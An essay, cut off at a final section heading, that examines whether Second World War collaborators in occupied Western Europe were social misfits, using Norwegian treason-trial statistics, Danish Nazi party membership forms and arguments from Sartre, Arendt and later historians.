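# Were Wartime Collaborators Social Misfits? The Marginality Thesis and the Postwar Records

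## The claim that collaborators were misfits, and what would test it

In every country that Germany occupied during the Second World War, some people knowingly helped the occupier, whether from belief, for gain or under pressure. Historians call them collaborators. The marginality thesis is the claim that collaborators came disproportionately from people who were poorly integrated, unsuccessful, criminal, disturbed or falling in status. The opposing view is that they broadly resembled the rest of the population.

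Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940, and the Netherlands, Belgium and France in May. All five countries already had parties that looked to fascist Italy or Nazi Germany as a model. Norway had Nasjonal Samling (NS) under Vidkun Quisling, Denmark had the DNSAP, and the Netherlands had Anton Mussert's National Socialist Movement (NSB). Belgium had two, the Flemish VNV and the mainly French-speaking Rex. In France the most important was the Parti Populaire Français (PPF), led by Jacques Doriot, a former Communist. None of these parties had come close to winning power in elections. The occupation brought them recruits and favours, and the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, also sought volunteers in their countries. The narrower term "collaborationist" means a collaborator who joined or supported a movement that wanted Nazi Germany to win.

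After the liberation, police, courts and purge commissions investigated several hundred thousand people across these countries. These investigations produced trial files, the records that police, prosecutors or courts made about suspects. The parties left membership records, the forms or cards they filled in when someone joined or left. Neither source covers all types of collaborator equally well.

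Historians were late to study these records. According to Jankowski's *In Defense of Fiction* (1991), in France they long avoided rank-and-file collaborators because they had almost no evidence. The journal of the French committee for the history of the war published its first issue devoted entirely to collaboration in 1973, after seven on the Resistance. By then, writers had already made the misfit collaborator a familiar figure, mostly without counting anyone.

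### Sartre, Arendt and the men at the edge

In his 1945 essay "Qu'est-ce qu'un collaborateur?" ("What is a collaborator?"), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described collaboration as an individual decision by people whom French society had never properly absorbed. In the essay's most quoted line, he wrote that the workers and nearly all the peasants resisted, while most collaborators came from the bourgeoisie. But he denied that the bourgeoisie as a class had favoured collaboration. Jankowski regards the quoted line as dogma and finds the occupational data "a royal muddle on both sides".

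The model came from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had explained suicide rates partly by how closely groups bind their members. Sartre argued that collaboration, like suicide and crime, exists in every society, but that it stays mostly hidden until a defeat brings it out. Grégory Cormann, writing on Sartre's debts to Durkheim, notes that Sartre repeatedly objected to the idea of a collective consciousness standing above individuals. Sartre said the recruits were men who had not found a place in the large parties, among them Doriot, whom the Communists had expelled, and Marcel Déat, who had broken with the Socialists. He added people who had failed in journalism, the arts and teaching, and argued that the foreign power offered all these recruits a place that their own country had not.

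This argument rests on a few well-known people, who fit it less well than they seem to. Doriot had been mayor of the industrial town of Saint-Denis, and Déat had served as minister for air in 1936. A definition of "poorly integrated" broad enough to include a former minister could include nearly any collaborator.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the idea a longer history in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She was writing about the Nazi and other totalitarian movements, not about collaborators abroad, and she distinguished two groups that later writers often confuse. The mob is the residue of all classes, people whom society has thrown out and who hate it for that and call for a strong man. The déclassés, who are part of the mob, are people who have lost the social position they were born to or once held. Arendt thought that the scandals of the French Third Republic had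 produced many of them, and she described Hitler's early party as almost entirely "misfits, failures, and adventurers".

The masses, by contrast, appear when the class system breaks down, along with the parties that had represented each class. For Arendt, the chief characteristic of a member of the masses is "his isolation and lack of normal social relationships"; he need not be a failure or a criminal. A movement can demand total loyalty from him because nothing else gives him a place in the world. Such people may be the majority of a country, and Arendt insisted that highly cultivated people were also strongly drawn to these movements. If she is right, a membership register should show failure and disgrace among the founders and leaders, and loneliness, with no particular failure, among the many who followed.

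In *The Nazi elite* (1951), the American social scientist Daniel Lerner and his colleagues tried to quantify something similar. They used entries in a Nazi *Who's Who* of 1934 and described many of the leaders as "marginal men", meaning people who lacked many of the predominant attributes of their society. This definition is weak because most people lack several such attributes if the list is long enough.

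*The Gauleiter and the Social Origins of Fascism* (Rogowski, 1977) reports a narrower test, based on 63 Gauleiter, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, from before 1933. Ronald Rogowski sorted education into four levels and occupation into five, worked out which occupational level each level of education normally led to in early twentieth-century Germany, and counted a man as having fallen if his job was below that level. For comparison, Rogowski reworked a 1959 survey of West Germans and found that about 15 percent of those who began work before the First World War had fallen in this sense, as had about 12 percent of those who began in the 1920s. At those rates, 63 ordinary men of the period would have included eight or nine who had fallen, so only a number well above that among the Gauleiter would support the thesis. The baseline is rough because each percentage rests on about 90 people.

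Rogowski reversed the déclassé explanation. He argued that in a society with rigid class lines, the likely rebel is someone who has risen and then finds the old elite closed to him. Later work on ordinary party members points the same way. *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich* (Blum and de Bromhead, 2017) examined social mobility and Nazi membership. According to the Economic History Society's *Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich*, the odds of membership were almost twice as high for someone from a higher-status background as for someone from a low-status one, and members also climbed further than non-members. These findings are hard to reconcile with any general theory of fascism as a refuge for people who had lost status. They do not settle the question for occupied countries, where joining could mean siding with an invader and losing the respect of one's neighbours.

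### Ordinary recruits, and who wanted to believe in them

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), on a German reserve police battalion whose members became mass killers. Browning asked what group of men could not become killers if these men could. *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, 2026) takes up the question with the membership cards of about 11 million Nazi Party members. For each year, it compares a county's new members with the county's population on eight characteristics, including farm work, self-employment, religion and sex. Early joiners differed a good deal from their neighbours. The difference shrank as the party grew, and was smallest in the early 1940s.

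This is strong evidence that the party became socially broad, but it is weaker evidence against the marginality thesis than it looks, because the eight characteristics don't include criminal convictions, unemployment or a lack of friends. A party could match its county's proportions of farmers, Protestants and women and still have recruited the least successful farmer in every village. The finding does show that the date of joining matters, since conclusions about the members of 1928 would have been wrong about those of 1940. In an occupied country, the same could be true of people who joined before and after the invasion.

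After 1945, the claim that collaborators were misfits let the nation disown them as a fringe it had never much liked. Jankowski describes the Gaullist version, in which collaborators of every rank were "a handful of miscreants" in an otherwise united France. The translator who introduced Sartre's *Paris sous l'Occupation* (1944) to English readers thought that outright collaboration had indeed been rare, but that resistance was far less common than the later myths allowed. Most people had simply got by, and regarding collaborators as misfits spared them the discomfort of comparing their own conduct with that of collaborators.

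If collaborators were ordinary people, the rest of their generation could be compared with them. This view suited critics of the wartime generation, and it suited former collaborators, who could present themselves as normal people who had backed the wrong side. Louis Malle's film *Lacombe, Lucien* (1974) showed a peasant boy who joined the Gestapo's French helpers after the Resistance had turned him down. Some critics were furious at the suggestion that he might as easily have joined the Resistance. None of this shows which view is true, but it is a reason to distrust descriptions of collaborators that aren't backed by counts.

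### What "marginal" could mean

The thesis bundles together at least five conditions, and they need different evidence.

Earlier convictions are the easiest to count, because states kept penal registers. The count has to stop at the invasion, or at the day a person joined, since the war created new offences and new temptations. The type of offence also matters, because a "criminal record" can mean a fine for poaching or a sentence for armed robbery.

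Unemployment varies greatly from year to year. Rogowski cites Peter Merkl's reanalysis of several hundred autobiographical essays by early Nazis, in which 15.9 percent of the writers had been out of work at least once between 1928 and 1933, and calls the rate rather high. About six million Germans were out of work at the worst of the Depression, so whether 15.9 percent is high depends on how many comparable Germans had lost a job in the same years.

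Falling status can mean ending up below one's schooling or below one's father, and the two measures can give different results. On Rogowski's scales, a labourer's son who attends a Gymnasium, the academic secondary school, and becomes a clerk has risen above his father but fallen short of his education. A writer can therefore choose to call him either déclassé or a social climber.

Mental disorder is even harder to assess, because only some defendants saw a psychiatrist or psychologist, and because officials of the time wrote freely about character. In 1945 a court-appointed psychologist in Marseille described a drifter who had joined the PPF as weak and short-sighted. Jankowski compares this with notes that gendarmes in southern France made in May 1943 on young men they had caught hiding from forced labour in Germany, who were on their way into the Resistance. The gendarmes called them weak,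 passive and easily led. If officials used the same words for both sides, those words may reflect the officials' habits more than the collaborators' character. A diagnosis or hospital stay from before the war is better evidence.

Sartre and Arendt cared most about the last condition, a shortage of family, club or church ties, but official forms record it worst, and researchers often have to rely on marital status instead. Jankowski calls the collaborator "the quintessential loner", but the people described in the same article had social ties. A student in Marseille joined the PPF through his parents' friendship with its local leader, a barman because his customers suggested it, and a carpenter on a co-worker's advice. Another man said he had joined the Milice, the Vichy regime's paramilitary force, to avoid being sent to Germany, because his widowed mother, wife, baby, sister and a grand-nephew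 all lived off his work. These men seem to have lacked a prior loyalty that conflicted with joining, which is different from being isolated. Bosshart and colleagues found that social ties also drew people in in Germany, where early party members recruited later ones from the same families and workplaces.

A person can be marginal on one measure and not on another. The father in the Milice had work and a full household. Paul Hinkler, one of Rogowski's Gauleiter, had a respectable profession as a schoolteacher, but he had recurrent psychological problems after the First World War, and his employers forced him to retire in 1925. He would count as normal in a study of occupations but not in a study of medical histories. If meeting any one of the five conditions makes a person marginal, many people will count as misfits, including neighbours who never collaborated.

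### The over-representation ratio

The test of the thesis is the over-representation ratio, which is a group's share of party members divided by its share of comparable people in the population. A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the party as among comparable people, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common in the party.

The result depends largely on whether the comparison group is truly comparable. Suppose a party has 1,000 members, 900 men and 100 women, and 120 of them (12 percent) had a conviction before they joined. Among all adults in the country, half of whom are men, 10 percent of men and 2 percent of women have a conviction, or 6 percent overall. The ratio is 12 / 6 = 2, so the party appears to attract criminals.

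But the party is nine-tenths male. If its members had convictions at the national rates of 10 percent for men and 2 percent for women, we would expect 900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.02 = 92 convicted members, and the ratio drops to 120 / 92, or about 1.3. If all the members also live in one port city, where 13 percent of men and 3 percent of women have a record, the expected number becomes 900 × 0.13 + 100 × 0.03 = 120. The ratio is then exactly 1, so the members are no more likely to have a record than other people of their sex in their city.

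Age matters in the same way. Older people have had more years in which they could be convicted, while young men are more likely to have a recent conviction, so a party with mostly young members should be compared with young people in general. Matching can also raise a ratio. If 6 percent of a party's members have a criminal record and the national figure is about the same, the party looks average. But if its members all come from farming districts where the figure is 3 percent, the ratio is 2.

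Bosshart and colleagues show that this problem affected earlier work on Nazi members, which used a much smaller sample. Switching between weighting counties equally and weighting them by population reversed whether areas strong in agriculture, industry and trade each appeared over- or under-represented.

Jankowski compares collaborators with resisters instead. Of 313 political internees in Provence, eight were unemployed, five of them housewives, and nine had criminal records. These low figures suggest that the Resistance attracted few drifters, but they cannot show that collaborators were unusual, because resisters may have been unusually settled. Jankowski also says that the Vichy police preferred to target Communists. Many of those Communists were men with jobs.

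Finally, most members of a group can be ordinary even when the ratio is high. In the invented party with a crude ratio of 2, 88 of every 100 members had no criminal record. "Collaborators were criminals" is a much stronger claim than "criminals were over-represented," but writers on the subject easily confuse the two.

### Members, auxiliaries, informers and profiteers

"Collaborator" covers people who did very unlike things, and there is no reason to expect one profile to fit them all.

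Party members paid dues, went to meetings and sometimes took office. They are the largest group for which a nearly complete list exists, and the fairest test of whether a movement drew on the whole society. Armed auxiliaries served in the police units, militias and military formations that fought or hunted people for the Germans. This work might attract men already used to violence, but armed bodies can also set high entry standards. In Germany, the SS required physical fitness and, for its higher ranks, schooling, and its members were younger and better educated than the party at large.

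Informers passed on information about Jews, resisters and men in hiding, some for a bounty and others out of a grudge. The image of the collaborator as a loner fits informers poorly, because a person has to know neighbours, colleagues or relatives to betray them, although a professional bounty hunter could manage with fewer ties.

Profiteers traded with the occupier, and the larger ones needed something to trade. Jankowski's examples range from the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas to a miller and a baker in Marseille. Such people stood above the average on most measures of status, so a thesis about failures does little to explain them. Below them were the many who took German wages. One police list from near Versailles names 28 artisans and 24 unskilled workers whom the Germans employed, but only five people in managerial or professional posts, and the police noted nothing else unusual about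 any of them. Whether a driver or cook who worked for the Germans counted as a collaborator depended on the country and the court. A historian who includes such workers will get a poorer and more ordinary-looking group than one who counts only party members and people who bore arms.

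## Norway, where party membership itself was a crime

In Norway, joining Nasjonal Samling after the invasion, or simply staying in it, was treason, so police did not have to show that a member had done anything for the Germans. According to *Intended Pariahs* (Vaale, 2024), Norway set a lower threshold for punishment than any other formerly occupied country in Western Europe and held the most extensive trials. The Norwegian files therefore include many members who paid their dues and did little else, whom prosecutors elsewhere might have ignored.

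### How membership became treason

The Norwegian government in exile in London made NS membership a crime by decree on 22 January 1942. Seemann (2019), in *Citizen Outcasts*, traces the reasoning through the government's papers. Tens of thousands of people had joined, but the prewar courts had handled only five or six thousand cases a year, so ministers wanted a penalty other than prison. They chose the loss of "public trust", which meant losing the right to vote, serve in the armed forces, run a company or practise any licensed profession. The Ministry of Justice thought this might be as severe as three years in prison. Ministers also feared lynchings at the liberation and hoped to prevent them by promising beforehand that every member would be punished.

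The resistance drafted a second decree, which the government issued in December 1944. It covered anyone who had belonged to NS or a linked organisation after 8 April 1940, the day before the invasion, or who had applied or agreed to join. It also covered support for the party, improper business with the enemy, and "active" treason, a catch-all for other help to the Germans. The most serious cases fell under the older Penal Code. The law professor Andenæs, in *Rettsoppgjøret i Norge. Et supplement*, reported soon after the war that the courts had mostly settled the constitutional questions as the decrees' drafters expected.

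The Penal Code required courts to examine each defendant's intent, but Vaale found that the authorities judged intent inconsistently, and usually summarily, in the cases of some 30,000 passive members. This was poor law, but it helps anyone studying who joined, because the prosecutor's opinion of a member's character matters less when a name on a list is enough for a conviction.

The authorities made exceptions. They punished hardly anyone who had left the party before the first decree, and they generally did not charge passive members who had left by 1 February 1942, when Quisling became head of a national government. From the autumn of 1945 they also ignored ordinary members of the party's youth organisations who had left by the age of 18 or were still under 18 at the liberation.

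### From 92,805 cases to 46,085 people punished

The main source for the results is Statistisk Sentralbyrå's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954), the national statistics office's account of the treason cases. It quotes the director of public prosecutions, who counted about 92,805 cases. Prosecutors dropped 37,150 of these, or 40 percent, for lack of evidence. They waived prosecution in about 5,500 more, and the courts acquitted 1,375 defendants.

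The statisticians made their own count, including each person only once, and found that the authorities had held 51,384 people liable. Of these, 46,085 were punished and 5,299 received a waiver. Seemann writes that all 46,085 received a court sentence, but about 27,000 of them had accepted a penalty without a full trial, usually a fine or a loss of rights that the prosecutor proposed in writing. Their files are likely to be thinner than those of people who stood trial.

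The table gives Statistisk Sentralbyrå's figures for the people punished, with each person under their most serious offence.

| Most serious offence | Men | Women | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treason under the Penal Code | 5,001 | 90 | 5,091 |
| "Active" treason | 9,859 | 2,852 | 12,711 |
| Economic treason | 2,811 | 544 | 3,355 |
| Support for NS | 1,999 | 939 | 2,938 |
| Membership alone | 10,266 | 11,631 | 21,897 |
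| Other offences | 66 | 27 | 93 |
| Total | 30,002 | 16,083 | 46,085 |

Nearly half of those punished had only been party members, and among women the share was almost three in four. Women made up about 40 percent of everyone held liable for membership under the treason law. With that many women, the party was probably recruiting couples and families as well as single men, although the statistics include no family data to confirm this.

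The legal categories are imprecise. Informers were classed under the Penal Code or under "active" treason depending mainly on whether their sentence was above or below three years. The label "membership alone" also understates what some of the people in that row did. When the prosecutors' office checked a sample of those sentenced to more than six months, it found that many had been very active. They had spread propaganda, led local branches, attended weapons courses or taken part in raids. The number of passive members among the punished was therefore somewhat below 21,897.

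These figures cover about three-quarters of the party's wartime members. According to party records, the main organisation had 6,943 members in October 1940 and 43,289 in January 1944, and just over 60,000 people belonged at some time during the occupation. Statistisk Sentralbyrå estimated that more than 45,000 of the people held liable had been members. The rest of the membership probably consisted largely of people who had died and the early leavers and teenagers whom the authorities had decided to spare. If people who left early were better integrated or more sensitive to their neighbours' disapproval than those who stayed, the punished members will look slightly more marginal than everyone who joined.

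Coverage is much worse for collaborators outside the party. Prosecutors dropped 37,150 cases. At most about 15,000 members escaped liability, so even if all of them had their cases dropped, more than 20,000 of the dropped cases must have concerned people who had never belonged to NS. Business cases failed especially often. The authorities opened about 16,400 but held only 3,970 people liable for economic treason, including those who had also committed a graver offence. Economic treason was harder to prove from complicated accounts than party membership was from a card. The Norwegian figures therefore include too few of the larger profiteers, who were seldom failures or outcasts.

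### Earlier convictions

Of the 30,002 men punished, 2,356 (7.9 percent) had an earlier conviction, as did 216 (1.3 percent) of the 16,083 women. These figures include suspended sentences and accepted fines but exclude petty offences and convictions outside Norway.

For comparison, 44.7 percent of the men and 30.2 percent of the women punished for ordinary crimes between 1946 and 1952 had been convicted before, according to Statistisk Sentralbyrå. These rates are far higher than the collaborators' rates, which shows that the collaborators were not the usual clientele of the criminal courts. It does not show that they were ordinary Norwegians, because some ordinary offenders commit crimes repeatedly and almost any other group would look law-abiding beside them. Statistisk Sentralbyrå itself called the comparison unsatisfactory.

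The over-representation ratio requires a different number, the share of all Norwegian adults who had a conviction. The official statistics don't give this share, but their yearly totals allow a rough estimate. Before the war the courts punished just under 4,000 people a year for crimes, about 3,650 of them men. If 45 percent of these men had been convicted before, as in the postwar figures, then about 2,000 men a year received their first conviction. If each lived another 30 to 40 years, Norway would have had 60,000 to 80,000 men with a conviction, or 5 to 7 percent of the roughly 1.2 million men aged about 15 or over.

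On that estimate, the ratio for the punished men is between about 1.2 and 1.6. For women, the same calculation gives a population share of 0.6 to 0.8 percent and a ratio of around 2, but it is based on only 216 convicted women. People with a criminal record were therefore probably somewhat over-represented among Norwegian collaborators, but they were far from typical.

The estimate could be wrong in several ways. It assumes that crime and reoffending were about as common in earlier decades as in the late 1930s and the postwar years. Statistisk Sentralbyrå thought its information on earlier convictions was probably incomplete, especially for people who had accepted a penalty without trial or whose only offence was membership, so the true ratio may be higher. On the other hand, the published figures do not separate convictions before the invasion from those during the war. The population figure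 also includes teenagers, whereas four-fifths of the men punished were 25 or older, so matching for age would lower the ratio.

Comparing the punished men with other men from the same places would also lower it, because the punished were more urban than the population as a whole. In Oslo, 11.5 percent of the punished men had an earlier conviction, compared with 9.4 percent in the other towns and 6.1 percent in the countryside. The published tables do not give the share of other men in those places who had an earlier conviction.

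The share of people with earlier convictions varied clearly with the type of treason. Among both men and women, it was highest in cases of "active" treason and next highest in economic cases, where it was particularly high for male NS members. It was also relatively high among men convicted under the Penal Code of helping the enemy, but low among those also convicted of attacking the constitution. That charge was usually brought against prominent politicians, whose backgrounds had probably been checked.

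Among women punished for "active" treason who were not party members, 5.0 percent had a criminal record, as did 3.3 percent of non-member women punished for economic treason. The figure was 0.8 percent for women who had been both active and members, and 1.1 percent for those punished for membership alone. Criminal records were thus more common among women who had helped or traded with the Germans without joining NS. This fits a marginality thesis limited to hired helpers and opportunists, and counts against one about party members.

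Crimes committed alongside the treason follow a similar pattern. Of the people held liable under the Penal Code, 24.1 percent had also committed another crime, such as assault or causing someone's unlawful imprisonment by informing on them, compared with 1.9 percent of members who were liable only under the treason law. But these crimes were committed during the occupation, many as part of the collaboration itself, so they don't show whether the offenders had criminal records before the war.

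### Occupation and class

Four of the five kinds of marginality do not appear in the treason statistics. Prosecutors supplied the information on a form adapted from the one for ordinary crime, with questions about sex, age, earlier convictions and punishment. The statisticians left out occupation, education, finances, family and upbringing because prosecutors and courts were already overworked and the answers would probably have been unreliable. They included one question about private life, whether the punishment had ended a marriage, but nobody answered it.

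The statisticians also had trouble establishing how old each person had been at the time of the offence, because the forms often gave only the date it had begun, and sometimes a wrong one. When the prosecutors' office checked about 300 people whose calculated age was under 18, it found so many errors that the statisticians abandoned the detailed age groups. In the rough groups that remain, 7 percent of those punished were under 21. This is a poor measure of the party's appeal to the young, since prosecutors had deliberately spared many teenagers. The differences between offences are more informative. Among men, 12.3 percent of those punished for "active" treason were under 21, compared with 2.7 percent of those punished for membership alone. Many of the young men in the active group had volunteered for the front.

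The party's own files contained occupational data, but Statistisk Sentralbyrå warned against using them to find out where NS had recruited. The files recorded the job each member held in November 1944, and the statisticians assumed that a great many members had changed occupation since joining. The classification of jobs was also uncertain. If an unemployed clerk joined in 1940 and the party found him a post in local government, the 1944 figures would count him as an official, and NS would seem to have attracted officials. The error would hide the people the marginality thesis is about, those for whom the party was a way to advance.

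In *The spread of nazism as a diffusion process* (1980), the political scientist Stein Ugelvik Larsen analysed recruitment to NS from 1933 to 1945 and compared its course in different occupations and regions. "Diffusion" means that membership spreads from person to person, as a rumour does. In the simplest model, the number of people who join in a given month is k × M × (P − M), where M is the number of members, P is the number of people who could ever be persuaded, and k measures how easily one person recruits another. Growth is slow at first because there are few members to recruit others. It is fastest when half of the potential recruits have joined, and then it levels off.

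A sudden rush to join, shortly after the Germans had banned all the other parties, explains the national totals for NS better than contact alone. Net membership rose by almost 17,000 in the three months after October 1940, but by only about 10,600 in the whole of 1941 and 6,700 in 1942. If some 50,000 people were open to joining, the simple contact model puts the fastest growth around January 1941, when the party had reached about half that number, but growth collapsed at that point. National totals can hide local chains of recruitment, though, so it is worth comparing occupations and regions separately.

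Larsen concluded that higher-status people formed the party and lower-status people then filled its ranks. This fits poorly with Arendt's account of the mob, which would lead one to expect failures to build such movements and others to follow. The pattern resembles the German one in one respect, since Bosshart and colleagues also found that early members differed from the population more than later ones did. But a person's occupation indicates their status without showing whether it was rising or falling.

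Records for a better test still exist. Digitalarkivet's *NS Riksøkonomiavdeling, NS medlemsregister, Serie I "Avgjorte saker", no. 26* is the catalogue entry for one box of an NS membership register in the National Archives, with surnames from Nor to Ols. Comparing new members with the census population of their own district and year, as Bosshart and colleagues did for Germany, would remove much of the distortion in the 1944 figures. Linking the same people to prewar tax records could also show whether their incomes had been falling before they joined.

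### Places and prisoners

Collaborators' places of residence are better documented than their occupations. The authorities held 45.7 of every 1,000 men liable in Oslo, compared with 9.7 in rural Hordaland, around Bergen. Towns generally had higher rates than the countryside, partly because the administration and the party's headquarters were there. The exceptions were Hedmark and Oppland, two inland counties in the east, where the rural rate was higher. Statistisk Sentralbyrå connected this with the party's relatively strong prewar support in both counties.

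The marginality thesis does not easily explain such differences. Every county has failures and loners, but it is hard to believe that Oppland, at 43.1 per 1,000, had more than four times as many as Hordaland. An existing local party, whose members could recruit relatives and neighbours, is a more plausible explanation. Oslo's figure should be read with some caution because NS drew its own people to the capital, where they counted as residents.

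Haakon Bingen found a similar geographic pattern among the prisoners. He was secretary to a committee the government had appointed in the autumn of 1945 to study the social circumstances of collaborators, and he surveyed 7,400 people who were in custody or prison that December. Official counts give 7,945 prisoners on 1 January 1946, so the survey must have reached the great majority. Hedmark, Oslo, Akershus, Oppland and Østfold, all in the east, had the most prisoners relative to population.

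Statistisk Sentralbyrå, which had access to the unpublished manuscript, reports Bingen's reservations. Local authorities had probably followed different rules about whom to lock up, and the survey covered nearly every camp in the east but missed small and remote ones elsewhere. Prisoners were also a minority of those eventually punished, and presumably included many of the more serious suspects. The geographical result is more credible than these problems suggest, because Bingen found much the same pattern in the party's membership figures, which did not depend on who was in prison.

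Bingen also concluded that people's surroundings strongly influenced whether they joined NS. Andenæs had the same impression, based partly on the court cases. If they were right, many members joined because people around them had, and such people can hardly have been short of social ties. They may still have been cut off from everyone outside their circle, particularly once other Norwegians began to shun NS members. Bingen also tried to examine the collaborators' special problems but gave up because the material was inadequate. The committee dropped its plans for further studies for much the same reason.

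### What the psychiatrists could show

In 1954 Statistisk Sentralbyrå knew of no large study of the causes of collaboration, or of collaborators' social backgrounds and mental dispositions, but it knew of several smaller psychiatric ones. The most relevant was by Ørnulv Ødegård, a professor of psychiatry, who presented preliminary results on the incidence of mental disorder among "Norwegian Quislings" at a congress in Copenhagen in 1947. The psychologist Ragnar Christensen completed the work and published it in 1953.

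Incidence, the number of new cases over a period, is the right measure because it can be compared with the rate among other Norwegians of the same age and sex. But the timing of the illness is crucial. After May 1945 NS members faced arrest, the loss of their jobs and the contempt of their neighbours, any of which could bring on a breakdown. A high rate after the liberation would therefore be weak evidence of what kind of people had joined in 1940.

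In *The Psychiatry of Quislingism*, Øyvind Giæver (2004) examines the research on collaborators that Norwegian psychiatrists began immediately after the war. Giæver calls its methods "puzzlingly shallow" and concludes that the limits of the science of the day do not fully explain this, and that the general ostracism of collaborators did much to shape the psychiatrists' attitude. If so, the researchers had absorbed the assumption they were supposed to test, and their descriptions of collaborators' personalities deserve less trust than a plain count of hospital admissions would.

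The studies of women have further problems. In 1948 Augusta Rasmussen published a study of the intelligence of 310 "tyskertøser", the title's insulting term for women who had relationships with German soldiers. The authorities did not list such relationships as a kind of treason, so her results cannot be applied to the 16,083 women whom the state punished. Olaug Bassøe's psychiatric study of the same year did cover female collaborators, but only 50. Nearly three-quarters of the women punished had done nothing worse than belong to the party, and a psychiatrist looking for cases in 1948 was more likely to meet those who had done more.

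## Denmark's party membership forms and its convicted collaborators

Danish courts, unlike Norwegian ones, did not punish people merely for belonging to a Nazi party. A Dane could pay dues to the DNSAP throughout the occupation and never be charged, while someone who had never joined could go to prison for working as an armed guard for the Germans. The party's members and the convicted collaborators were therefore largely different people. The historian Malene Djursaa studied the members through their application forms, and the sociologist Karl O. Christiansen studied convicted men.

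A cavalry captain named Lembcke founded the Danish Nazi party in 1930 on the German model, and Frits Clausen, a doctor from South Jutland, on the German border, led it from 1933 until almost the end of the war. Djursaa (1980) estimates in *Who were the Danish Nazis?* that the party had about 5,000 members at the end of 1939. Membership rose quickly after the invasion of April 1940 and peaked at about 21,500 in March 1943. That month the party did very badly in a parliamentary election, and by the end of the war it had only about 12,500 members. Some 40,000 people, or 1 percent of the population, belonged at one time or another.

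### How the forms survived

On 4 May 1945, the day the German forces in Denmark surrendered, resistance workers seized the party's offices and froze the contents. The archive moved several times before the police passed it to the State Archives in 1955. It held the original application forms, a card index of people who were still members in 1945, another of former members, and files on the party's local and national leaders.

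Resistance workers also published an illegal list of members, which they had presumably copied from the card indexes while guarding them. Two students at Copenhagen University, Brix and Hansen, used this list in 1947 for the first sociological study of the membership. The list contained only about half of the members, though for a long time people thought it was complete. Nobody fully knows how the other half came to be missing.

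The list was large enough, since a random half of the membership would have been an excellent sample. But if the copyists had skipped some drawers or left out people they wanted to protect, the list could be badly skewed, and nothing in it would show how. It cannot simply be a list of those who stayed to the end, because it has far more than 12,500 names. Djursaa checked the students' results against an unfinished card index, arranged by occupation, that a government department had compiled after the war. She concluded that their study was unreliable and would have to be redone.

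She drew a 10 percent random sample of the application forms and looked up each person in the other files. Taking every tenth form would have been quicker, but it might have picked too many people from some regions, because the party had for some years given each region blocks of membership numbers. She discovered this halfway through the eight months of coding. The sample of about 4,000 is large enough for most purposes. If half the people in it have some characteristic, the true share is very probably within two percentage points of that. The results are less precise for the 1930s, when few people joined.

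Founders who soon dropped out are largely missing from the forms, which is a serious gap. Lembcke seems to have taken the membership lists with him when Clausen replaced him in 1933, so most of the members known from the first three years are those who filled in a new form for Clausen. From Arendt's account of the mob, one would expect to find failures and adventurers among exactly these missing founders, but the Danish forms cannot show whether there were any.

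### Who joined, and when

The early members were young. In 1935, 21 percent were aged 21 to 25, compared with 11 percent of the population, a ratio of 1.9. People over 40 made up 26 percent of the party and 43 percent of the population, a ratio of 0.6. By 1945 the two ratios had moved to 1.4 and 0.8. The average age at joining hardly changed in 15 years, so the shift came from the core of the membership growing older and from young members tending to leave sooner. Djursaa thought an excess of young people was typical of fascist parties, and perhaps of any new party, so it is weak evidence on whether the members were misfits.

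Women's share of the recruits rose from about 10 percent in the early 1930s to about 30 percent at the end, and was 21 percent overall. Recruitment also shifted from the countryside to the towns. In 1931–33, 60 percent of new members lived in rural areas and 5 percent in Copenhagen and its suburbs. In 1940–41 the figures were 20 and 39 percent, and by 1944–45 only 10 percent of recruits were rural. Danes working in Germany also began to join during the war, and they made up most of the 23 percent of recruits in 1942–43 who lived abroad.

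Djursaa found the party's overall class mix largely unremarkable, although she had not yet compared it with the population's. The timing was more striking, because people of higher status joined earlier, as Ugelvik Larsen also found in Norway. By the end of 1940 the party had recruited 85 percent of all the "lower upper class" members it would ever have, compared with 72 percent of the upper middle class, 63 percent of the lower middle class and 50 percent of the middle working class.

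The 85 percent figure may be unreliable because the class is tiny. Djursaa took her status scale from the sociologist Kaare Svalastoga. According to the Danish criminology textbook *Kriminologi* (Hurwitz and Christiansen, 1971), Svalastoga put only about 7,000 people in the whole country in the lower upper class. If 1 percent of them joined the party, there were 70 members, and a tenth of 70 is seven. Even if this class joined at five times the average rate, the percentage would rest on about 35 forms. The steady fall through the larger classes, from 72 percent to 50, is much better evidence.

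The cut-off date, the end of 1940, was almost nine months after the invasion. Many people joined in those months, so the percentages do not separate those who joined in peacetime from those who joined under German occupation. Voting figures from Copenhagen help a little, because they show that the party's support was already spreading down the social scale before the Germans came. In 1935 the party did better in well-to-do conservative districts and was insignificant in working-class ones, but by 1939 the difference had disappeared. Part of the change in the party's membership may also reflect the move from country to town, if farmers who owned their land were giving way to urban workers.

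This evidence fits the claim that the party came to rely more on people of modest status over time, but it doesn't appear to support the stronger claim that social failures built the party. Most working-class people had never held a higher position, so their arrival doesn't indicate that the party was drawing in people who had lost status.

### Who was still there in 1945

About 67 percent of those who joined had left before the party dissolved in May 1945. The share was 76 percent among members from the capital and its suburbs, 66 percent among those from other towns, and 55 percent among those from country districts.

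Suppose that 1,000 people from the capital and 1,000 from the countryside joined the party. By May 1945, 240 of the members from the capital would remain and 450 of those from the countryside. A historian who had only the final list would count almost 1.9 rural members for each one from the capital, and might wrongly conclude that the party had appealed nearly twice as strongly to country people.

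A final membership list would also misrepresent members' occupations. Some 80 percent of salaried employees left the party, compared with just under 60 percent of people in agriculture, so at least twice as large a share of the farming group stayed to the end. The final list would therefore make the party look more agricultural and less white-collar than a list of everyone who had joined. This is a problem for testing the marginality thesis, because leaving out clerks and officials with steady jobs would make the party look like a refuge for people with few prospects.

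Village members were the most likely to stay in the party, even though everyone in a village would have known who the Nazis were. This fits poorly with the idea that the people who left were those who cared most about what their neighbours thought. One possible reason is that country people tended to join earlier, in the 1930s, when joining offered little except the satisfaction of belonging. Djursaa planned to test whether such recruits were more ideological and the wartime ones more opportunistic. Another possible reason is that in South Jutland, the party's stronghold, a Nazi farmer had other Nazis for company. The party asked people why they were leaving, but only about half gave a meaningful answer.

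### Clubs, unions and the order of events

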